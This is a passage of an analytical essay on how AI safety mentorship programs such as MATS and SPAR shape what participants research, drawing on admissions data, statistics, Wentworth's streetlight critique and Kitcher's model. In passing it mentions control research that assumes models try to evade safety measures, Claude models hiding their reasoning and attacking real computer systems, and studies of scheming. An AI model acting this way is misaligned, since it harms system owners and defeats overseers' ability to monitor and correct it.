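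*Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains that the estimate applies only to people at the cutoff. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good thought this was a serious limitation, saying that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that nobody comparable to those three gets rejected. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to find an AI safety role without the program. An estimate at the cutoff would also help funders decide whether to pay for ten more places.

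A study of borderline applicants is especially limited as a test of how a program affects research topics, because a few alumni become mentors or founders and choose topics for many other people. Such a study could find no effect and still miss most of the program's influence on what the field studies.

### Why MATS admissions have no clean cutoff

MATS's admissions are harder to study than the equation suggests. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 804 reached mentor review. Mentors then ranked 189 people; 126 got an offer and 63 went on a waitlist.

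Applicants' scores strongly influenced who reached the mentors, but had less influence on whom the mentors wanted. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants for empirical research into ten groups by score. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest-scoring group, 2% of the fourth-lowest, 28% of the fifth-lowest and 38% of the highest. Applicants with higher scores were generally more likely to be ranked, but the rate rose and fell from group to group, and no single score separated those who got in from those who didn't.

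At an earlier cutoff, roughly the top 600 applicants for empirical research advanced to the mentors. Researchers can sometimes use such a cutoff to estimate a program's effect, by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of admission. But crossing this cutoff barely raised an applicant's chance of admission, so the estimate would be useless because it would divide by a number close to zero. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way.

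A better approach would be to use each mentor's own ranking to compare the last people offered a place with the first people on the waitlist, treating the choice between them as if it had been made by chance. *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* notes that this approach still works when a score has only a few distinct values, as a short ranking does. However, a mentor with two places may have had a very good reason for ranking someone third, in which case the choice was not close to random.

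Comparing people within one mentor's list also accounts for differences in what mentors want. In the summer 2026 analysis, interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight mentors valued software engineering and soft skills. People with different strengths therefore ended up in different research fields before the program taught them anything.

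Near-miss applicants also reapply or try other programs. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and people often apply to several programs at once. Someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may spend the same months at SPAR. The comparison would then measure the effect of MATS relative to the next best option, rather than relative to no mentored research at all.

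SPAR mentors also pick their own teams, and it is unclear how many score or rank their applicants. Unless mentors keep those scores or rankings, nobody can later identify the applicants who were almost accepted.

### Testing whether a program changes topics

To study whether a program changes the topics people work on, researchers could look at the methods used in their next papers. For example, they could compare applicants who narrowly got into a SPAR finetuning project with those who narrowly didn't, and see how many in each group used finetuning in their next paper, excluding any paper from the project itself. Both groups had wanted to work on finetuning, and both would have seen the same new ideas spread through the field, so if their methods differed, the program would be a likely cause.

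Deciding which method a paper mainly uses takes judgment, so the people classifying the papers shouldn't know which applicants got in. Commenters on the audit recommended the same precaution for career outcomes and wanted researchers to publish their definitions before looking at any data.

People who never publish are harder to account for. If researchers leave them out and the program helps some people publish for the first time, the two groups of authors are no longer comparable. Researchers could instead count how many people in each full group published a finetuning paper within two years. But a program that only helped people publish would then seem to push them toward finetuning, so a good study would report the publication rate separately.

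The number of people required is the biggest obstacle. Suppose 40% of rejected applicants use finetuning in their next paper, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55% among those who got in. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a common approximation is:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p is the average of the two rates (0.475) and d is the difference between them (0.15). This gives 16 × 0.475 × 0.525 / 0.0225, or about 177 people per group and 355 in total, all of whom would need to have published something.

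That is enough for a randomized experiment, but a discontinuity design needs more people, partly because admission and score are so closely related that a jump is hard to tell from a steep slope. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* says the design usually needs three to four times the sample of an experiment, which would mean about 1,060 to 1,420 people here. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, a working paper based on four earlier studies, found that it took 9 to 17 times as many, or roughly 3,200 to 6,000. Those studies typically had to discard about half their observations because they were too far from the cutoff, as the World Bank blog Development Impact explains. These multiples come from schools and could be quite different for research programs.

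SPAR has far too few finetuning mentees for this. If 500 mentees were spread evenly across a project list like spring 2026's, about 47 would work on finetuning. Even the simple comparison would take almost four rounds, and a discontinuity design with three to four times the sample would take 11 to 15 rounds, or more than five years. By then the field might have switched to other methods. A comparison using the summer 2026 round of MATS, with 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist, could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 22 points, even if everyone published and nobody on the waitlist got in later.

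Near-misses who join similar programs make a difference even harder to detect. If a quarter of all near-misses used finetuning as often as the admitted group as a result, the gap would shrink from 15 points to about 11, and the simple comparison would need about 316 people per group. A small study that found no clear difference would therefore be very weak evidence that the programs don't change research.

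Pooling several programs would help, and so would random assignment. One commenter on the audit suggested assigning applicants to programs at random and comparing their progress. SPAR could try this on a small scale with people who apply to two projects that use different methods. If both mentors wanted the same applicant, SPAR could randomly choose which project that person joined. Nobody would lose a place, although each mentor would risk losing a preferred applicant. The result would show whether working on a method for three months makes people more likely to use it later, but not what the field would study if SPAR offered a different list of projects.

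### Evidence from other sciences

No published study appears to have measured how mentored AI safety programs change what their participants later research. Studies of other sciences come closer, though most can't separate a mentor's influence from a student's choice of mentor.

*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It grouped each pair's papers into topics by which ones other researchers cited together, then calculated the share of a mentee's topics that the mentor had never published on. Very few mentees worked only on new topics. Among the top fifth by citations, most combined their mentor's topics with new ones, and mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics were cited most.

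In the average career, new topics brought in the fewest citations early on but overtook the mentor's main topics after about 20 years. This fits the idea that mentors have a long but weakening influence, but also the idea that students choose mentors who share their interests and later develop new interests. The study's career comparisons include only people with careers of about 30 years, so they leave out those who tried to become independent early and dropped out.

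*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) found that doctoral students of early-career advisors published more and received more citations. Students of more senior advisors did more "disruptive" research, but mainly if they already had a strong tendency to do so. SPAR has many early-career mentors, but these findings are associations from programs that last years, so they may not reflect the advisor's influence or apply to SPAR.

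The closest study to the one AI safety needs is from medicine. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 doctors who reached the interview stage when applying to a research training program at the US National Institutes of Health between 1965 and 1975. The 1,929 who attended spent two to three years working under experienced researchers, and the other 1,146 were the comparison group. Many of the doctors applied mainly because the program counted as military service during the Vietnam War, so the applicants included people with little prior interest in research.

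Because they had no cutoff score, the researchers estimated each doctor's chance of getting in from details such as medical school and earlier publications, then gave more weight to people whose admission outcome was surprising given their background. Before this adjustment, attendees published 93% more papers over their later careers than the comparison group; after it, they published 68% more. Attendees were also 15 to 21 percentage points more likely to start out in a research job.

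Among doctors who published after training, 26% of the average attendee's papers used molecular biology techniques, compared with 16% for the others. Attendees still did relatively more laboratory research after the adjustment. They also published more research connecting laboratory work with the treatment of patients, which the program was known for, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

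These results could still reflect selection if interviewers noticed something missing from the records. Azoulay and colleagues argue that short, unstructured interviews reveal little about ability, and that interviewers could hardly have recognized a talent for one style of research. Their argument is good for talent but less convincing for interests, because applicants interviewed to match with a specific laboratory, and a doctor who was keen on laboratory work could have said so.

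The study makes it plausible that early training can change the methods people use for decades. But two years of full-time work is about 4,000 hours, at least 15 times what a SPAR mentee works, and doctors who stayed for a third year differed even more from the comparison group. A MATS fellow who takes the full 12-month extension works around 2,500 hours, so a similar effect should be easier to find among those fellows than among SPAR mentees.

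## Whether concentration on a few methods harms the field

The research these programs host leans heavily toward experiments on current models, but nobody yet knows how much the programs push people toward that work. Some researchers think a young field should work this way, while others think the field is spending its few years of preparation on the wrong problems.

### Wentworth's streetlight argument

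John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who has mentored at MATS, holds the second view. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on rather than on those that could decide whether people survive powerful AI.

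His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two graduates, Alice and Bob, who join MATS or AI Safety Camp, or get a small grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He gets small but tangible results, feels encouraged and keeps his funding. In his account, after this happens to enough researchers, most of the field works on projects like Bob's, whether or not those projects matter.

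Wentworth admits that, on this model, the easy problems could also be the right ones. The model only implies that a method's popularity is poor evidence of its value. That is hard to dispute, and it applies well to a three-month program, since participants have to decide what to do next based on only a few months of results.

Wentworth's other explanation is more contentious. A third newcomer, Carol, realizes that tampered sensors would take away the feedback researchers normally learn from. She sees no way to begin, so within seconds her mind "flinches" and she goes back to something easier. She justifies the switch later, if at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. In Wentworth's experience, people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc flinch less because they recognize tools they could try. He blames the field's reliance on university groups,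 which mostly attract undergraduates without that knowledge, and wants physicists to form a largely separate community.

A physics doctoral student who read this wanted to help but knew of no way into the field except MATS, and feared ending up on problems chosen because they were easy rather than important. One commenter said that was likely, since the pressure would continue after the program, when fellows apply for extensions, grants and jobs. Another thought that even a useless project would let the student learn the field and argue with people about priorities. A commenter from the MATS side defended mentorship and peer criticism, but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and hoped to find money for some of them to explore for one or two years.

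Other commenters said the field has no room for slow work. One had left alignment research, partly because funders wanted tangible results in a few narrow areas, and proposed that funders bet on people instead of projects. Another thought almost all junior researchers chase papers for too long, although having one good paper helps. These complaints resemble Ngo's about shallow projects at MATS. But if good work can go years without visible results, funders can't easily distinguish it from work that will never have any. Nobody in the discussion had a solution.

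A smaller remedy would be to write up failures. In her months on the problem, Alice learned something about why it is hard, and if she leaves without recording it, the next person will have to learn it again. A program that asks for a final report could accept a report on a failed project as a good result.

### Replies from people who favor experiments

In a later review of Wentworth's post, one reader wrote that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritization, because working on an important problem is a bad use of someone's year if they can't make progress on it. The reader also thought Wentworth was mostly complaining that other researchers don't share his taste for physics-like work, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reply from the MATS side had said that undergraduates made up only about 20% of the fellows in roughly the last four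 programs.

Experiments also let researchers find out when they are wrong. One commenter guessed that persisting with doomed ideas had harmed alignment research about as much as streetlighting, and pointed to the many agendas from 2018 that have made little progress. Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who persists with a hard problem may have picked the wrong one. Another critic called agent foundations a castle in the clouds, built on loose analogies with evolution and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. This critic thought the community's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment. Defenders answered that machine learning theory uses similar idealizations, and that the critic had no better-grounded way to predict what a superintelligent system would do.

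The history of AI gives some support to the experimenters. For years, many language and vision researchers thought neural networks imitated only the surface of intelligence, so they didn't consider making them bigger to be real progress. A commenter who recalled this added that academics at first paid little attention to some of the papers that turned out to matter most, including the GPT-2 paper.

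Wentworth replied that every field produces mostly poor work, and that he objects because in alignment the poor work is what spreads. He judges a result by whether it will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem, and thinks most attempts to adjust the behavior of current models fail that test. But he largely exempted interpretability, saying that its culture was close to what he would want and that it might plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long. This exemption matters for the mentored programs because they host a lot of interpretability research.

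The two sides disagree more about time than about method. One commenter, harsher about the field than most, believed it would eventually solve the real problems by working outward from easy ones, but far too late. But short timelines are also a problem for slow theoretical work. If good conceptual work takes a decade without visible results, as other commenters said it had for Darwin and Einstein, a newcomer who starts now could also be too late.

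Most of these replies don't refute the selection argument, since none of them shows that popular methods became popular because they work. The claim about flinching is based on Wentworth's impressions of other people's thoughts. One researcher had the opposite impression, that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew did work that made sense for the main problem, but added that things might be very different at MATS or in academia.

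### When concentration is a loss

Too many researchers could end up using the same method even if each chose it on its merits, a problem the philosopher Philip Kitcher examined in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). If every scientist picks the method most likely to succeed, nobody pursues the less promising one. But a scientific community usually does best when some of its members pursue it, because the main method may fail and because the hundredth person on a method adds less than the tenth.

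An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Of 100 researchers, n work on approach A and m on approach B, and their chances of success are:

P(A) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

P(B) = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−m/20))

A can never have more than a 60% chance and B never more than 30%. The number 20 sets how quickly extra people stop helping. The first 20 people on A bring its chance to 38%, and another 40 raise it to 57%, so the last 40 can add less than three points. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

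P = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

This figure peaks at about 68.2%, with 62 people on A and 38 on B. It is 67.8% at 72 and 28, 64.1% at 90 and 10, and 59.6% with everyone on A. A mild imbalance therefore lowers it very little, while near-total concentration lowers it by several points.

The first few people on a neglected approach also contribute the most. When the split is 90 to 10, moving ten people from A to B adds 2.6 points, and moving another ten adds only 1.2. If theory has a reasonable chance of success, this would be a reason to value small programs such as Dovetail and PIBBSS.

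Whether it does is one of several assumptions behind these figures. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| People on A / B | Original example | B's limit is 3%, not 30% | A and B can't both succeed | Extra people stay useful for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 / 38 | 68.2% | 58.4% | 82.8% | 34.6% |
| 72 / 28 | 67.8% | 59.3% | 81.0% | 35.9% |
| 90 / 10 | 64.1% | 59.8% | 71.1% | 37.4% |
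| 100 / 0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 37.9% |

*The last column replaces 20 with 100 in both formulas.*

If method B has almost no chance of succeeding, it hardly matters that everyone works on method A. Someone who thinks agent foundations is that unlikely to succeed can therefore accept Kitcher's reasoning and still see no problem with SPAR's project list.

The third column is closer to Wentworth's view. In this scenario, experiments on current models are enough if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, but only deeper theory will work if it is hard. Each approach then covers the cases in which the other fails, and the result is 23 points lower with everyone on A than with the 62 to 38 split.

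In the last column, concentration is the best policy because A is so large a problem that even the hundredth person working on it helps a lot. Critics who call the field too concentrated imply that its popular methods already have about as many people as they can use.

The example also treats researchers as interchangeable, but a good experimenter may be of no use to a theory project. An approach may need a minimum number of people before it produces anything, in which case the first ten people on B would achieve little. And people who share a method can reuse each other's code, as they have in research on emergent misalignment, so an extra person may help the others.

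Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit may divide themselves between approaches better than scientists who care only about finding the answer. Suppose success on either approach earns the same prize, shared equally by everyone who worked on it. With 72 people on A and 28 on B, each person can expect about 0.8% of a prize, so nobody gains by switching. The community then does only 0.4 points worse than it would with the best split. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and in such cases the rule encourages scientists to spread across approaches in a way that serves society well.

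Newcomers to AI safety face different incentives. Their rewards are a paper, a reference or a place in the next program, and they get these long before anyone knows which approach will work. Suppose approach A gives a newcomer a 90% chance of having something to show after three months and approach B gives 20%, however many people are already working on each. Then everyone thinking about their career picks A, and the split is 100 to 0. This is Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob in Kitcher's terms. The trouble is that the field rewards visible progress on any problem, not that newcomers are ambitious.

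### How concentrated the field is

Arb Research, which also assessed AI Safety Camp, tried to map technical AI safety by research agenda in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The review covers the year to November 30, 2025, and organizes about 800 links. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behavior by training it and checking the result. Only 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Arb estimates that 100 to 200 work on interpretability research that tries to identify a network's mechanisms, according to *Reverse engineering*, a page on the review's website.

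On these figures, iterative alignment has at least ten times the staff of unlearning. But Arb lists 18 publications on changing models through training, in the narrower sense, and 18 on unlearning. Its lists are only selections, and company teams publish a small part of their work, but staff counts and paper counts still give very different pictures of the field.

MATS's early 2024 estimate of roughly 500 people in the whole field of technical AI safety also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Arb uses the term for the teams at most AI companies that train models to behave well after their initial training. MATS's total is so low that it must have left out many of these people. If they are counted, one approach dominates the field.

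Arb also counts papers and agendas in narrower categories. *Evals* lists 34 papers on testing what models can do, 13 on how well they act autonomously and 11 on what they know about themselves and their situation. In *Orthodox Problems*, Arb links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the tendency of a goal-directed agent to resist shutdown or correction. Agendas range in size from a handful of people to hundreds, so four times as many agendas does not necessarily mean four times the effort.

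Inoculation prompting shows how quickly the mentored programs can add to this map. It has its own entry in the review, although the technique was only a few weeks old when the review period ended. Three of the seven researchers Arb names for it, Ariana Azarbal, Daniel Tan and Victor Gillioz, were mentors on SPAR's next project list.

The review can't settle the argument with Wentworth. Arb's staff spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. They tried to include early and hard-to-judge work, but say they mostly failed and captured "legible work on legible problems". A survey like this would tend to overlook the research that Wentworth thinks the field should value.

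It does help with a question that Kitcher's model leaves open, which is what counts as a single approach. SPAR's spring 2026 list had 61 technical projects based on experiments and three on theory, a ratio of about 95 to 5. In the invented example, that split would give a 62% chance of success, six percentage points below the best split. But this treats the 61 projects as one approach, and they don't all rely on the same assumptions. According to Arb, the case for iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Research on control starts from the worst case, in which a model is already trying to get around its safety measures. Two SPAR teams could run very similar tests on the same model, one for iterative alignment and one for control, and only the first would have wasted its time if models turned out to be good at deception.

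Different methods can also share a weakness. Evaluation, finetuning and interpretability projects mostly rely on the assumption that findings from today's models will still hold for much more capable ones. If they don't, much of the work in all three areas will lose its value at once. A program trying to spread its risks would therefore consider each project's assumptions as well as its method.

### How well researchers can compare projects

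A field could safely follow its best judgment if that judgment were reliable. *TASTE*, Anthropic's benchmark of research proposals, provides some evidence on this, because its developers first had to find out how much experienced researchers agreed with each other.

The developers started with 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. Each was for one or two people over four months, and all concerned control, model organisms or scalable oversight. The developers used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer what questions might have led to these proposals, and added some questions of their own. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions. Ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals. For each question, four of them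 rated the proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark keeps only pairs in which a confident researcher saw a clear difference, and other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time.

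In 23% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, people expected different results, for example about whether a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, a smaller-scale form of the dispute between Wentworth and his critics. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

These proposals had passed several rounds of filtering and all belonged to one style of research, so they may have been about equally good. Researchers would probably agree more often about a random sample of ideas. The study also didn't ask anyone to compare an experiment with a theory project. But program organizers face a similar task when they choose among proposals that are all good enough. If ten experienced people can't agree which proposal is better, a program loses little by choosing the one on a neglected topic.

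The result also weakens the reply that people chose their methods on the merits. They may have tried to, but a method's merits are hard to judge in a single project, and factors like a mentor's reputation or the chance of publishing a paper can easily sway the decision.

### Interpretability changes direction

Interpretability is one example of a field where many newcomers learned one method and the leading teams then moved on. In winter 2023-24, more than half of MATS's final presentations featured interpretability. The field's most ambitious goal at the time was to break a network into its parts and explain completely how it works.

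Two of the best-known teams have since turned away from that goal. On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on test tasks. The team urged others in the field to do the same. Neel Nanda, who has mentored many MATS fellows, co-wrote the announcement.

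Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly been trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. It now prefers research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. The team also helps investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, where it matters what the model was "thinking" at the time. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text looks more feasible.

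Someone who spent 2024 learning to decompose networks has therefore seen two major employers lose much of their interest in that specialty within about two years. Most of the training is probably still useful, because neither team has given up interpretability and both need people who can run careful experiments on a model's internal activity. Fellows who learned how to test whether a decomposition tool works are better off than those who learned only to use one. MATS had decided to take on less mechanistic interpretability well before either team's announcement.

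The retreat itself could be a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that much of the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, a theory called superposition. They then trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts instead of studying the neurons directly.

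Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image model behind much of this evidence, and attributes the results to flaws in its design and weak tools for studying it. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata's working hypothesis is now that researchers can understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Other groups will need to test this, partly because Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability.

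If Cammarata is right, many people spent years on a workaround because they shared a premise that few of them rechecked. It would also be wrong for everyone to follow DeepMind and Anthropic now. With 100 to 200 people in reverse engineering, the field can move most of them to practical problems and still keep enough on the older question to find out whether it was abandoned too soon. SPAR and MATS will find this split difficult if their interpretability mentors mostly come from, or hope to join, the teams that changed course.

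### The charge of insularity

A change of direction at two companies can affect so many newcomers partly because the field is small and closely connected. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that researchers who share funders, offices, friends and partners can mistake groupthink for truth, and that research then clusters around a few ideas. It names MATS and ARENA among the programs that depend on a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for powerful AI.

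Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the field, joked that everyone has a reason to join in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." Language researchers outside the mechanistic interpretability community complain that newcomers to it pay little attention to mainstream conferences and so rediscover existing methods.

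Insularity can also affect how researchers interpret their results. Another group of researchers has compared studies of scheming AI with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when scientists who hoped for a certain result read too much into what the animals did. These researchers take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it. They pointed out that most papers on scheming are written by a small set of people, most of whom already expect very powerful AI soon.

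Insularity undermines the invented example's assumption of independence. Two teams that use different methods may still make the same mistake if they trust the same people and answer to the same funder. Some of the field's observers also share that funder, Coefficient Giving, which paid for Arb's review and is the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. Transformer still published the criticism, but the overlap shows how few sources of money there are.

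Researchers who defend the arrangement mostly point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair found it much easier to vet applicants to Dovetail if he already knew them. In computer science, overworked academic reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, while the community's forums can produce detailed criticism within days. Transformer concedes that academics form closed circles too.

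Speed is a good reason to skip a slow conference, but it doesn't explain why so few outsiders see the work at all. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has heard other reasons from safety researchers who don't publish in the usual places. They say everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy.

The part-time programs are less closed in one respect, since they take people who live far from Berkeley or London and may know nobody in the field. But these newcomers rarely choose the topics, and they have little time to learn what researchers in other fields have already found. A mentee with 65 hours can't read ten years of research on language models, so whether the team repeats old work depends mostly on whether the mentor has read it.
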